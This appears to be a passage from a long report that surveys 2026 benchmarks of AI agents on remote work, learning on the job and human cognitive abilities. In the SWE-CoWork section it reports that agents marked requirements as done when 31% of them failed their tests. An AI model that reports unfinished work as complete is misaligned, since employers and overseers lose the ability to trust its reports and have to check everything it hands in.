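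GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, got full marks on 24% of the roughly 150 public tasks, and Fable 5 in Claude Code got full marks on 22%. Neither got full marks on any of the 38 hardest. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when an expert would have used specialist software.

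### A day at a simulated company

Freelance projects mostly come one at a time, but employees handle several duties at once and depend on other people. Wong (2026) built *ORGWorld* to test agents under these conditions. In each of its 56 simulated companies, the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project involving several departments, and only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. New events during the day require the agent to change its priorities.

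A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

ORGWorld's simulated colleagues may be easier to work with than real ones. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares several such tests, they follow behavioural scripts that ORGWorld's designers wrote. A high score shows that an agent can get what it needs from 15 scripted colleagues, but a real colleague might misremember the deadline or agree to help and then forget.

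### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job. It failed every task he gave it, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this attempt used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

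The graders used a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and held AI to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. These weaknesses are serious in a researcher but might not matter to a client who wants a scanned floor plan redrawn.

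With so few tasks, a model can score zero even if it is able to do some of the work. A model that could meet the standard on a fifth of Epoch's work would fail all 11 randomly chosen tasks about 9% of the time.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can look nearly finished or nearly useless, depending on the test.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
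| GDPval | work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% | – |
| ORGWorld | every duty done, nothing prohibited | – | 69.6% |
| RLI | work a client would accept, at least as good as a freelancer's | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | full marks from the scoring program | 24.0% | – |
| Epoch's own work | the standard for Epoch's employees | – | 0% |

GDPval and the RLI both compare AI's work with a person's and count ties as successes, so most of the 79-point gap between GPT-5.5's scores on the two tests probably comes from the choice of projects. GDPval has many reports and spreadsheets, while the RLI has many animations and 3D models and leaves out most writing projects. The choice of projects can also change which model leads. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many RLI projects.

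Whether a test gives partial credit also makes a large difference to scores. On the easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 65% but got full marks on only 38% of them. The gap is even larger in *SWE-CoWork*, a test in which agents write software for a simulated company. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments (Xuan, 2026). At Epoch, Fable 5.2 earned 82% of the points but completed no tasks.

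Both ways of scoring are reasonable, because the usefulness of partly finished work depends on the job. A client can't use 82% of a bridge design, but an editor could easily use 82% of an article draft and fix the rest.

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose an ORGWorld day had 20 duties and mistakes were independent. A model that did each duty correctly 98.2% of the time would solve about 70% of the days, and one that did so 92.3% of the time would solve about 20%. The large gap between Fable 5.2 and most other models could therefore come from a fairly small difference in reliability.

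The tests also have different standards for the same kind of work. When Epoch had models analyse a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee. The task would have counted as a success if Epoch had used the contractor standard. ORGWorld's programs check whether the agent did the right things in time, so correct but uninspired work can pass, whereas Epoch's staff decide whether they would publish the model's work.

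### Completing all 240

An agent that completed every RLI project would be able to animate an advertisement, lay out an apartment, build a game and draft a contract, all well enough to satisfy a paying client. No human freelancer could do all of that. Mazeika and colleagues think such an agent would probably have many of the general abilities people have, as long as it hadn't been trained specifically to do well on this test. They contrast it with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An agent with broad abilities might be able to do those jobs too.

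This argument is reasonable because the projects are varied and mostly private. But as in GDPval, each brief and its files contain everything needed, and the 2025 instructions told agents not to ask questions.

Two other benchmarks suggest how much this matters. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the criteria when experts had prepared an environment for each task, but 68.0% when they had to work with everything an employee in that role could see. In SWE-CoWork, agents normally have to collect requirements from 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 took 93% of its first questions to the right person but collected only 64% of the requirements colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering.

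When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, the share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Agents also marked requirements as done when 31% of those failed their tests, so an employer would have to check everything such an agent handed in, even if it never needed to ask a question.

An RLI project ends when the judges make their decision, so the index doesn't test how an agent handles problems that appear later, such as a bathroom door that hits the sink once the room is built, or a client's request for a change three weeks later. The index also excludes work that takes time to evaluate. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could take responsibility for something over several months.

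The range of work is limited too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A perfect RLI score would be good evidence for general AI in Mollick's sense, but much weaker evidence that an agent could replace an architect who also visits building sites and negotiates with contractors.

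The freelancers had done 89 previous jobs on average, and had presumably learned from some of their mistakes. An agent starts each RLI project without any memory of the others, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it could get better at a job by doing it.

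## Tests of learning on the job

A new employee is rarely very productive on the first day. A few weeks later, they know where the files are and which clients pay late, and they work faster and make fewer mistakes. An AI model doesn't improve this way by itself. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed after the developer releases it, so processing a thousand invoices doesn't change them.

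Many people think learning on the job is the most important ability that other tests miss. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains why this ability would matter. A system that learned well could start out bad at a job and become good at it, as Nilsson wanted his teachable systems to do. It would also be harder to check for dangerous abilities before release, because it could acquire them afterward.

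### Where a lesson can be stored

Suppose an AI bookkeeping agent reads 3/4 on a Dutch client's invoice as March 4, and its user explains that the date is April 3. The agent can keep this lesson in its current session, in saved notes or in its weights.

Within the session, the correction is part of the model's input, so the model will probably get the next Dutch date right. A new session starts without the correction. Even the same session can lose it, because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary may leave out the correction.

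The agent can save a note and read it in later sessions, but it has to recognize that the lesson is worth saving, find the note again and apply it in the right cases. If the note just says "dates are day-first", the agent will misread dates from the next American client.

Developers can also train the model further, so that its weights store the lesson and the model needs no reminder. But training a neural network on new material can damage its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and Javed work on. The benchmark results below all come from models with fixed weights, so they don't show what a model with continually updated weights could do.

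### Learning gain and its control

Learning gain is the improvement in an AI system's score that comes from its own earlier experience of similar tasks. A rising score alone doesn't establish it, because later tasks may be easier. For example, an agent might score 40 on the first of ten tasks and 65 on the last. If a fresh copy with no experience of the first nine scores 60 on the last task, then experience added only 5 points, and the other 20 came from the last task being easier.

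A test of learning on the job needs to compare a system with the same system doing the same task without its earlier experience. This comparison also works when tasks get harder. *ContinualSkillBench* has five sets of 100 connected subtasks in order of increasing difficulty, so an agent's score could fall even though it was learning. Doing the subtasks in sequence usually helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and subject.

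Now suppose experience takes one system from 80 to 82 out of 100 and another from 40 to 65, each compared with a fresh copy of itself. The learning gains are 2 and 25 points. The first system had less room to improve, so Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain by the room available:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

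The first system gained 2 of a possible 20 points, or 10%, and the second gained 25 of 60, or 42%. The second is clearly the better learner on this evidence, but the first is still 17 points better at the work. An employer who needs someone for a week should choose the first. For a year, the second might be better if it keeps improving, but the employer can't tell from two scores whether it will.

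Dividing a gain by the room left for improvement exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale. A system that goes from 98 to 99 out of 100 has a normalized gain of 50%, and one that drops from 98 to 97 has a gain of −50%, although both changes could be chance.

A system can also improve greatly through learning without being general. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess almost from scratch by playing against itself, but the resulting program was as narrow as Deep Blue. A test of progress toward general AI therefore has to check whether a system can learn many unrelated kinds of work.

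Some tests that appear to measure learning only measure memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that in many benchmarks the system receives a history, such as a long chat log, and then answers questions about it. The memory scores in batteries of cognitive abilities have a similar limitation. An agent might recall every complaint a client has made and still repeat the mistakes that caused them.

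Help during a test can also be mistaken for learning. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps a later test the same and varies what the agent experienced before it. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained about 12.6 points. But every model lost much of its gain from hints once the hints were gone.

Researchers divide learning over time into plasticity, which is how readily a system takes in something new, and stability, which is how well it keeps and reuses what it learned earlier. Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier tasks. If an agent scores 70 on payroll after practising it, then 55 when retested after learning invoicing, its forgetting is 15 points.

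Plasticity and stability can conflict. An agent that rewrites its notes after every surprise will adapt quickly when a tax rate changes, but it may also discard a good rule because of one odd invoice. If it never revises its notes, it will keep the good rule but also keep using the old tax rate.

### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

EBR-bench, which Epoch AI released on July 1, 2026, tests whether models get better at the board game Earthborne Rangers by playing it repeatedly. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch chose the game because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies, and because it demands long-term planning but little spatial reasoning. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. The score is the number of objectives completed,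 out of 21.

At launch, each model played 10 or 30 times in a row with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch told the models that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all completed far fewer objectives than the 20 an expert human completes. The newest models scored somewhat higher than models from a year before, but only because they started higher.

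The main tactical problem was what the game calls fatigue. Threats remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures attacking them, so they had about half as many rounds to score in as the expert did.

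They also made poor use of their practice. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Players should therefore try many decks while the results don't count. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 broad types and found that each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to get to the ones that counted.

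Epoch then gave the models an experienced player's strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This suggested that better notes alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the models couldn't fully use good advice. But Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which raised scores by more. The first guide may have helped less partly because it covered what to aim for but not exactly how to get there.

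### Better controls and human players

The July result was based on raw scores over repeated play. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a proper control that Epoch added later that month. In the normal condition, a model has eight practice playthroughs and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. In the control, it has only two playthroughs and no practice. The learning score is the difference between the scores in the two conditions. Both conditions take the better of two results, so the extra playthroughs don't give the model more chances at a lucky score.

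Epoch also recruited 15 people, of whom 13 stayed in the study. They had varying experience with games, used a text interface like the models' and could play for up to 60 paid hours. The best of them completed all 21 objectives. Because people can't forget the game and start again, Epoch compared their final two playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate how much they learned, since they knew their first attempts wouldn't count, although the transcripts suggest they were trying.

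Generality Labs, an outside auditor hired by Epoch AI, praised the game but criticized the conditions for learning. The models could carry knowledge forward only through compaction summaries and notes, and they left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditor suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch declined because keeping good notes without being told to is part of what it wants to measure. Employers might value that skill too, but a low score can then come from bad note-taking as well as from an inability to learn the game.

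At the time of the July audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3, so the title of Epoch's launch article is out of date.

The size of the gains is still uncertain. When Epoch changed the point at which compaction begins, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 moved in opposite directions, by 13.3 and 11.9 percentage points respectively. Each change equals more than two objectives, about as much as most models gained from eight rounds of practice.

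### One overpowered card

In its October *EBR-bench update*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let Astra avoid much of the fatigue management and careful travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how much it could do. Epoch had removed the card from the game and the reference materials in September, after checking that several other leading models scored about the same without it.

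Whether this was learning depends partly on when Astra found the trick. If it worked out what the card could do during its practice playthroughs, wrote that down and used it when the score counted, it did what the benchmark is meant to test. But if it spotted the card in the database before its first move, it was reasoning well about the rules, and the practice added little. A perfect score fits both explanations, but comparing Astra's full runs with two-playthrough runs in which it can also use the card would separate them.

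Astra's trick was fair, since the card was legal and Epoch's best human player used it too. A new employee who discovers a spreadsheet function that does half the job has learned something valuable, but that doesn't show that the employee has mastered that half or will cope when the software changes.

Epoch banned the card for a similar reason. It wanted to measure how well models learn the game as a whole, and when a benchmark depends on "one weird trick," models score either very high or very low. The drawback is that Epoch changed the rules after seeing a model succeed, and the next model may find a different trick. If testers ban every shortcut that AI finds, they will underrate systems whose main strength is finding shortcuts. Reporting results with and without the card avoids this, and Epoch plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as a side experiment.

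### EdgeBench and the learning curve

ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company behind TikTok, published a much more optimistic result on July 7, six days after Epoch's launch article. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, counting only the tasks with recorded times.

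An agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a judge, a separate program that checks the work against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score or comments. In one task, the agent had to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves. GPT-5.5 started with a rough version that scored 42.8 out of 100 and reached 67.0 after 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score rose most after the judge's scores for each component showed that its work was weakest on the motion of the two black holes.

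Individual runs were erratic, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, though, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time spent on the task, *S*max is the score at which the curve levels off, and *t*mid is the time needed to reach half that score. A larger *β* means a steeper rise. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it looks like a stretched S when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. With a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of one hour and a *β* of 0.5, an agent would have 30 points after 1 hour, 40 after 4 hours and 48 after 16 hours, so the last 12 hours would add fewer points than the 3 hours before them.

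The fit is extremely close, with an average *R*² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). A close fit is somewhat easier to get here because a best score so far can never go down, and averages of many rising curves tend to be smooth. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

*EdgeBench* also used the first 6.5 hours of each model's curve to predict the rest, with a typical error below one point. This is better evidence that the formula is useful, but scores didn't change much in the remaining hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, rose from 48.1 at six hours to 51.3 at twelve.

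The strongest evidence of learning is an experiment that compared two ways of running Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. Opus scored 43.0 points when it worked continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept the best result. Repeated attempts from scratch improve the best score only by luck, so keeping earlier work and feedback added 6.9 points.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

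*EdgeBench* reports that newer models also learn faster. ByteDance Seed picked 18 tasks on which models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It doubled about every three months, based on a line through the best two models at each date.

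Similar starting scores make this comparison fairer but don't remove all differences in prior ability. Two programmers may write equally bad first drafts of an unfamiliar program, and the more experienced one will still fix theirs faster, mostly by using what they already knew. ByteDance Seed ran the six-restarts comparison only with Opus 4.8, so the trend could include a lot of improvement in general skill. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so more frequent attempts don't fully explain the trend.

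The gains can't keep doubling for long on the same tasks. A model that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points, so a gain of 30 could double only once more, to 60. ByteDance Seed would then need harder tasks, and a doubling on one set of tasks isn't necessarily comparable with a doubling on another.

### Why the two tests disagreed in July

Both teams tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of models can't explain why one team found no learning and the other found a law of learning.

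Most of the difference is probably due to what the agent gets to keep. In most EdgeBench tasks, an agent improves one piece of work in response to feedback. If it fixes a bug in the third hour, the bug is still fixed in the tenth, even if the agent has forgotten how it fixed it. In EBR-bench, the agent starts every playthrough of Earthborne Rangers from the beginning, with only its memory and notes from earlier playthroughs to help it.

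The tests also differ in the feedback they give. The gravitational-wave judge scored each component separately, so GPT-5.5 could see which ones needed work. A player of Earthborne Rangers has to discover what the 21 objectives are, and may not see the effects of a bad decision about the deck until hours later. Feedback varies across real jobs as well. A programmer learns within seconds that a program has crashed, but a manager may wait a year to find out whether they hired the right person.

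The subject of a test also affects how well models do. Many EdgeBench tasks involve software or science, which developers train their models on heavily, while hardly anyone has reason to train a model on an obscure board game. Epoch AI took the July result as evidence that models are still fairly limited by what they were trained on.

The two results were compatible because, in mid-2026, agents could use feedback to improve a piece of work but were bad at turning one attempt into general advice for the next. An employee needs both abilities, but people usually mean the second when they say someone has learned the job. The gains on EBR-bench by October suggest that models have begun to acquire the second ability.

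### Streams of related problems

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench to test whether experience with one problem helps a system with the next. It uses professional work, whereas ARC-AGI-3, which also measures learning within an environment, uses unfamiliar games. Continual Learning Bench has six sequences, with 301 problems in total according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. Each sequence has hidden regularities that a system can discover only by working through it.

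In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately unhelpful labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, with no indication of which unit applies. The agent can make up to 15 lookups per question, and its score is the share of those it doesn't use. An agent that uses 12 lookups scores 20%, but once it has figured out the labels, it might use only 3 and score 80%. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

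Another sequence has 90 radio scans, and the agent has to work out which channels are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long stretches, so an agent that looks only at the current scan will keep missing them. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that a person could get better at it.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system through the sequences with and without its earlier experience. In the table, 0% is the performance of a fresh GPT-5.4, and 100% is the maximum score.

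| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalized gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
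| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Full transcript | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% |

The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned to predict sales and track radio channels, and experience also helped with the database. It gained very little in poker, programming or a sequence of medical studies. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that the answers were incorrect.

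A system's gain from experience should be reported alongside its score. Sonnet with its own notes gained nearly as much from experience as several higher-ranked systems, but it was so weak without experience that it ended up barely better than GPT-5.4 with no experience.

Keeping the whole transcript worked at least as well as the special memory systems. This may not hold in a real job. A model can read a transcript of a few dozen problems at once, but not one of a year of work, so the agent would have to choose what to keep. The models are also from early 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best current models learn.

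Asawa and colleagues separated stability from plasticity by measuring a system's gains after its environment changes. They used the gain on the first problem after a change to measure stability, meaning whether the system can transfer what it learned before, and the gain on the problems that follow to measure plasticity, meaning how fast it adapts. Sonnet with notes was the most stable. GPT-5.4 with a full transcript showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from adapting to each new version of the environment.

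### When memory gets in the way

Experience from earlier tasks can help with later ones only if the tasks have something in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language problems. Controlled sequences are designed so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a method from an earlier task is useful in a later one. Naive sequences put tasks one after another without planning such connections. The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly.

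In naive sequences, memory sometimes made agents worse. Wizwand's leaderboard *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists results for simulated science experiments. ReAct, a plain agent, succeeded on 64.4% of tasks, while two agents with memory systems, ReMem and ExpRAG, succeeded on 59.3% and 58.9%. The researchers' own design, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experiences before storing them and succeeded on 66.7%.

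AgentCL's headline scores can be misleading if read as measures of learning. Shu and colleagues' best accuracy was 66.7% on a controlled coding sequence and 44.5% on a naive one. The 22-point difference is between two sequences, so it doesn't measure a gain from learning. Measuring that gain would require comparing the same system's accuracy on the same sequence with and without its memory.

A mixed workload is more realistic than a sequence in which each task prepares the agent for the next. But the controlled sequence is a better test of whether an agent can learn at all, because an agent that doesn't improve over a mixed workload may have had nothing to learn from it.

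### When the workplace changes

An employee's tools and colleagues also change, and Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests how AI agents handle similar changes. It has 802 tasks, some taken from Agents' Last Exam. The agent's harness grows in stages, gaining new tools, new written instructions for particular skills, or new specialist agents that the main agent can delegate to. Nothing is removed, so the agent could in principle keep doing its old tasks exactly as before.

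*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) retested agents on earlier tasks after each expansion, without letting them carry any experience forward. The agents became worse at some of these tasks, with drops of up to 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding specialist agents. The paper calls this "harness-induced forgetting", a slightly misleading name because the model's weights and memory hadn't changed. The problem is closer to difficulty choosing from a larger set of options.

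In a second set of tests, agents could save lessons as the harness grew. Saving lessons sometimes helped a lot, but sometimes it had no effect or made performance worse. Methods that best preserved old abilities often made agents worse at using new ones, the usual conflict between stability and plasticity. For an employer, this means a good score from last month may not apply after a software update.

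*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests learning in simulated office work. An agent normally has to pass one level to unlock the next, so an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later levels, where it might have shown what it had learned.

### Andrew Ng's work trial

All these benchmarks have a fixed set of tasks, so developers can prepare for them, at least indirectly. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, proposed a test without this weakness, the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs a work trial lasting several days and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works through a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and Zoom.

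In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with continuing feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng thinks this is close to what the public means by general AI, and that companies that say they are about to achieve it usually use a much lower standard.

Unlike the other tests, the trial requires the AI system to follow training meant for people, deal with callers who don't explain themselves well, and use one day's feedback the next day. The judge can also change the job as soon as a developer gets good at it. The trial is expensive. Its difficulty will also vary between judges, so two companies' results may not be comparable unless the same judges test both systems.

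Passing a single trial wouldn't show much generality. A system that could pass 70% of all such trials has a 70% chance of passing one the judge picks at random. It would pass five randomly chosen trials in a row only about 17% of the time. Even ten passes in a row wouldn't be conclusive, since a system that fails a quarter of all trials would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

An AI system that matches a professional on customer-service calls after job training hasn't necessarily learned much from that training. Models' pretraining data includes many customer-service scripts, so a model might handle the calls well without any job training. Suppose a system gets 90% of calls right after the training, while an untrained copy and the professional each get 88%. The system passes, but the training raised its score by only 2 points. To separate learning from prior knowledge, judges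 could test an untrained copy too and base the trial on rules that exist nowhere else, such as an invented company's refund policy.

If one system passed dozens of varied trials like this, and did much better than its untrained copies, it would be able to learn most remote jobs about as well as a skilled person does in their first few days. That would be stronger evidence of general AI than a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because the system would have succeeded at work that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. The trials would not show whether the system keeps improving after the first week. People in skilled jobs often get better for years, but Ng's trial and ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers both end at about the point where a new employee starts to become useful.

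## Scoring AI on a list of human cognitive abilities

A failed work trial often doesn't show which ability the candidate lacked. An agent that handles customer calls badly may have forgotten the refund policy, misheard the callers or reasoned poorly about an unusual case. Psychologists who measure human intelligence split it into abilities such as memory, hearing and reasoning, give people short tests of each, and compare each person's scores with other people's.

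Two groups have proposed testing AI on a list of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, combines the results into one percentage. Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps them separate.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists built their list of abilities by looking at which test scores go together. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation (picturing a shape from another angle) and paper folding. Vocabulary and general knowledge have a correlation of 0.7, as do the two spatial tests, but the correlation between any verbal test and any spatial one is only 0.3. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few quantities underlying many scores, would find a verbal ability and a spatial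 ability. It would also find something that all four tests share, because people who do well on one tend to do at least slightly better than average on the others.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, came out of about a century of such studies. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results for his 1993 survey. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, at least loosely.

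The evidence that people's abilities correlate is very strong, but the exact list of broad abilities is more debatable. Critics such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argue that the tests mostly measure general intelligence, so separate scores for each ability add little. *A Definition of AGI* calls CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence", though one of the paper's co-authors, Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory.

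### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted CHC into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and motors.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
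| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
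| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | say which flat pattern won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Definition of AGI* describes types of tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can try similar tasks on an AI system and judge the answers. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders could give the same system different total scores.

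A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead comes from images and sound, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 couldn't handle at all. Most of the rest comes from reasoning, mathematics and reading.

GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, a combination that would be very surprising in a healthy person. The table understates the unevenness because no ability can earn more than 10 points, so GPT-5 gets no extra credit for knowing far more facts than any well-educated adult.

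The scoring is also coarse enough to hide progress. GPT-5 got 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning, a part of visual processing. But *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a set of spatial reasoning tasks where people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, from the year before, scored 43.8%.

Giving every ability 10% also produces some odd weights for the narrower skills within each ability. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. The paper uses equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%.

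A score of 100% would require mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many people with university degrees would score lower. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, we can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%.

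In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a poor guide to how current models would score. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was new, Todd guessed that the model would do better, especially on memory if it ran as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

### Why the zero for memory matters

In the tests of memory storage, an AI system has to do things like summarize the ending of a novel the user showed it the day before, or format a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 could not reliably retain such things from one session to the next.

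Users could partly get around this by pasting everything relevant into the model's input. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong ability (here, working memory for text) to compensate for a weak one. Long inputs are expensive and become impractical when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Web search, another example, can hide a model's tendency to make up facts, but it can't supply a memory of private conversations.

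Khoja and Hiscott reviewed the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably fix all of them except memory storage. They expected memory storage to require a breakthrough roughly as important as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half of the points for memory storage, since perfect scores on everything else add up to only 90%.

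Many agents now save notes between sessions, and it is unclear whether recalling a grocery list from those notes should earn points. *A Definition of AGI* treats external search as a workaround rather than real memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues deliberately assess only how well a system does something, regardless of how it does it.

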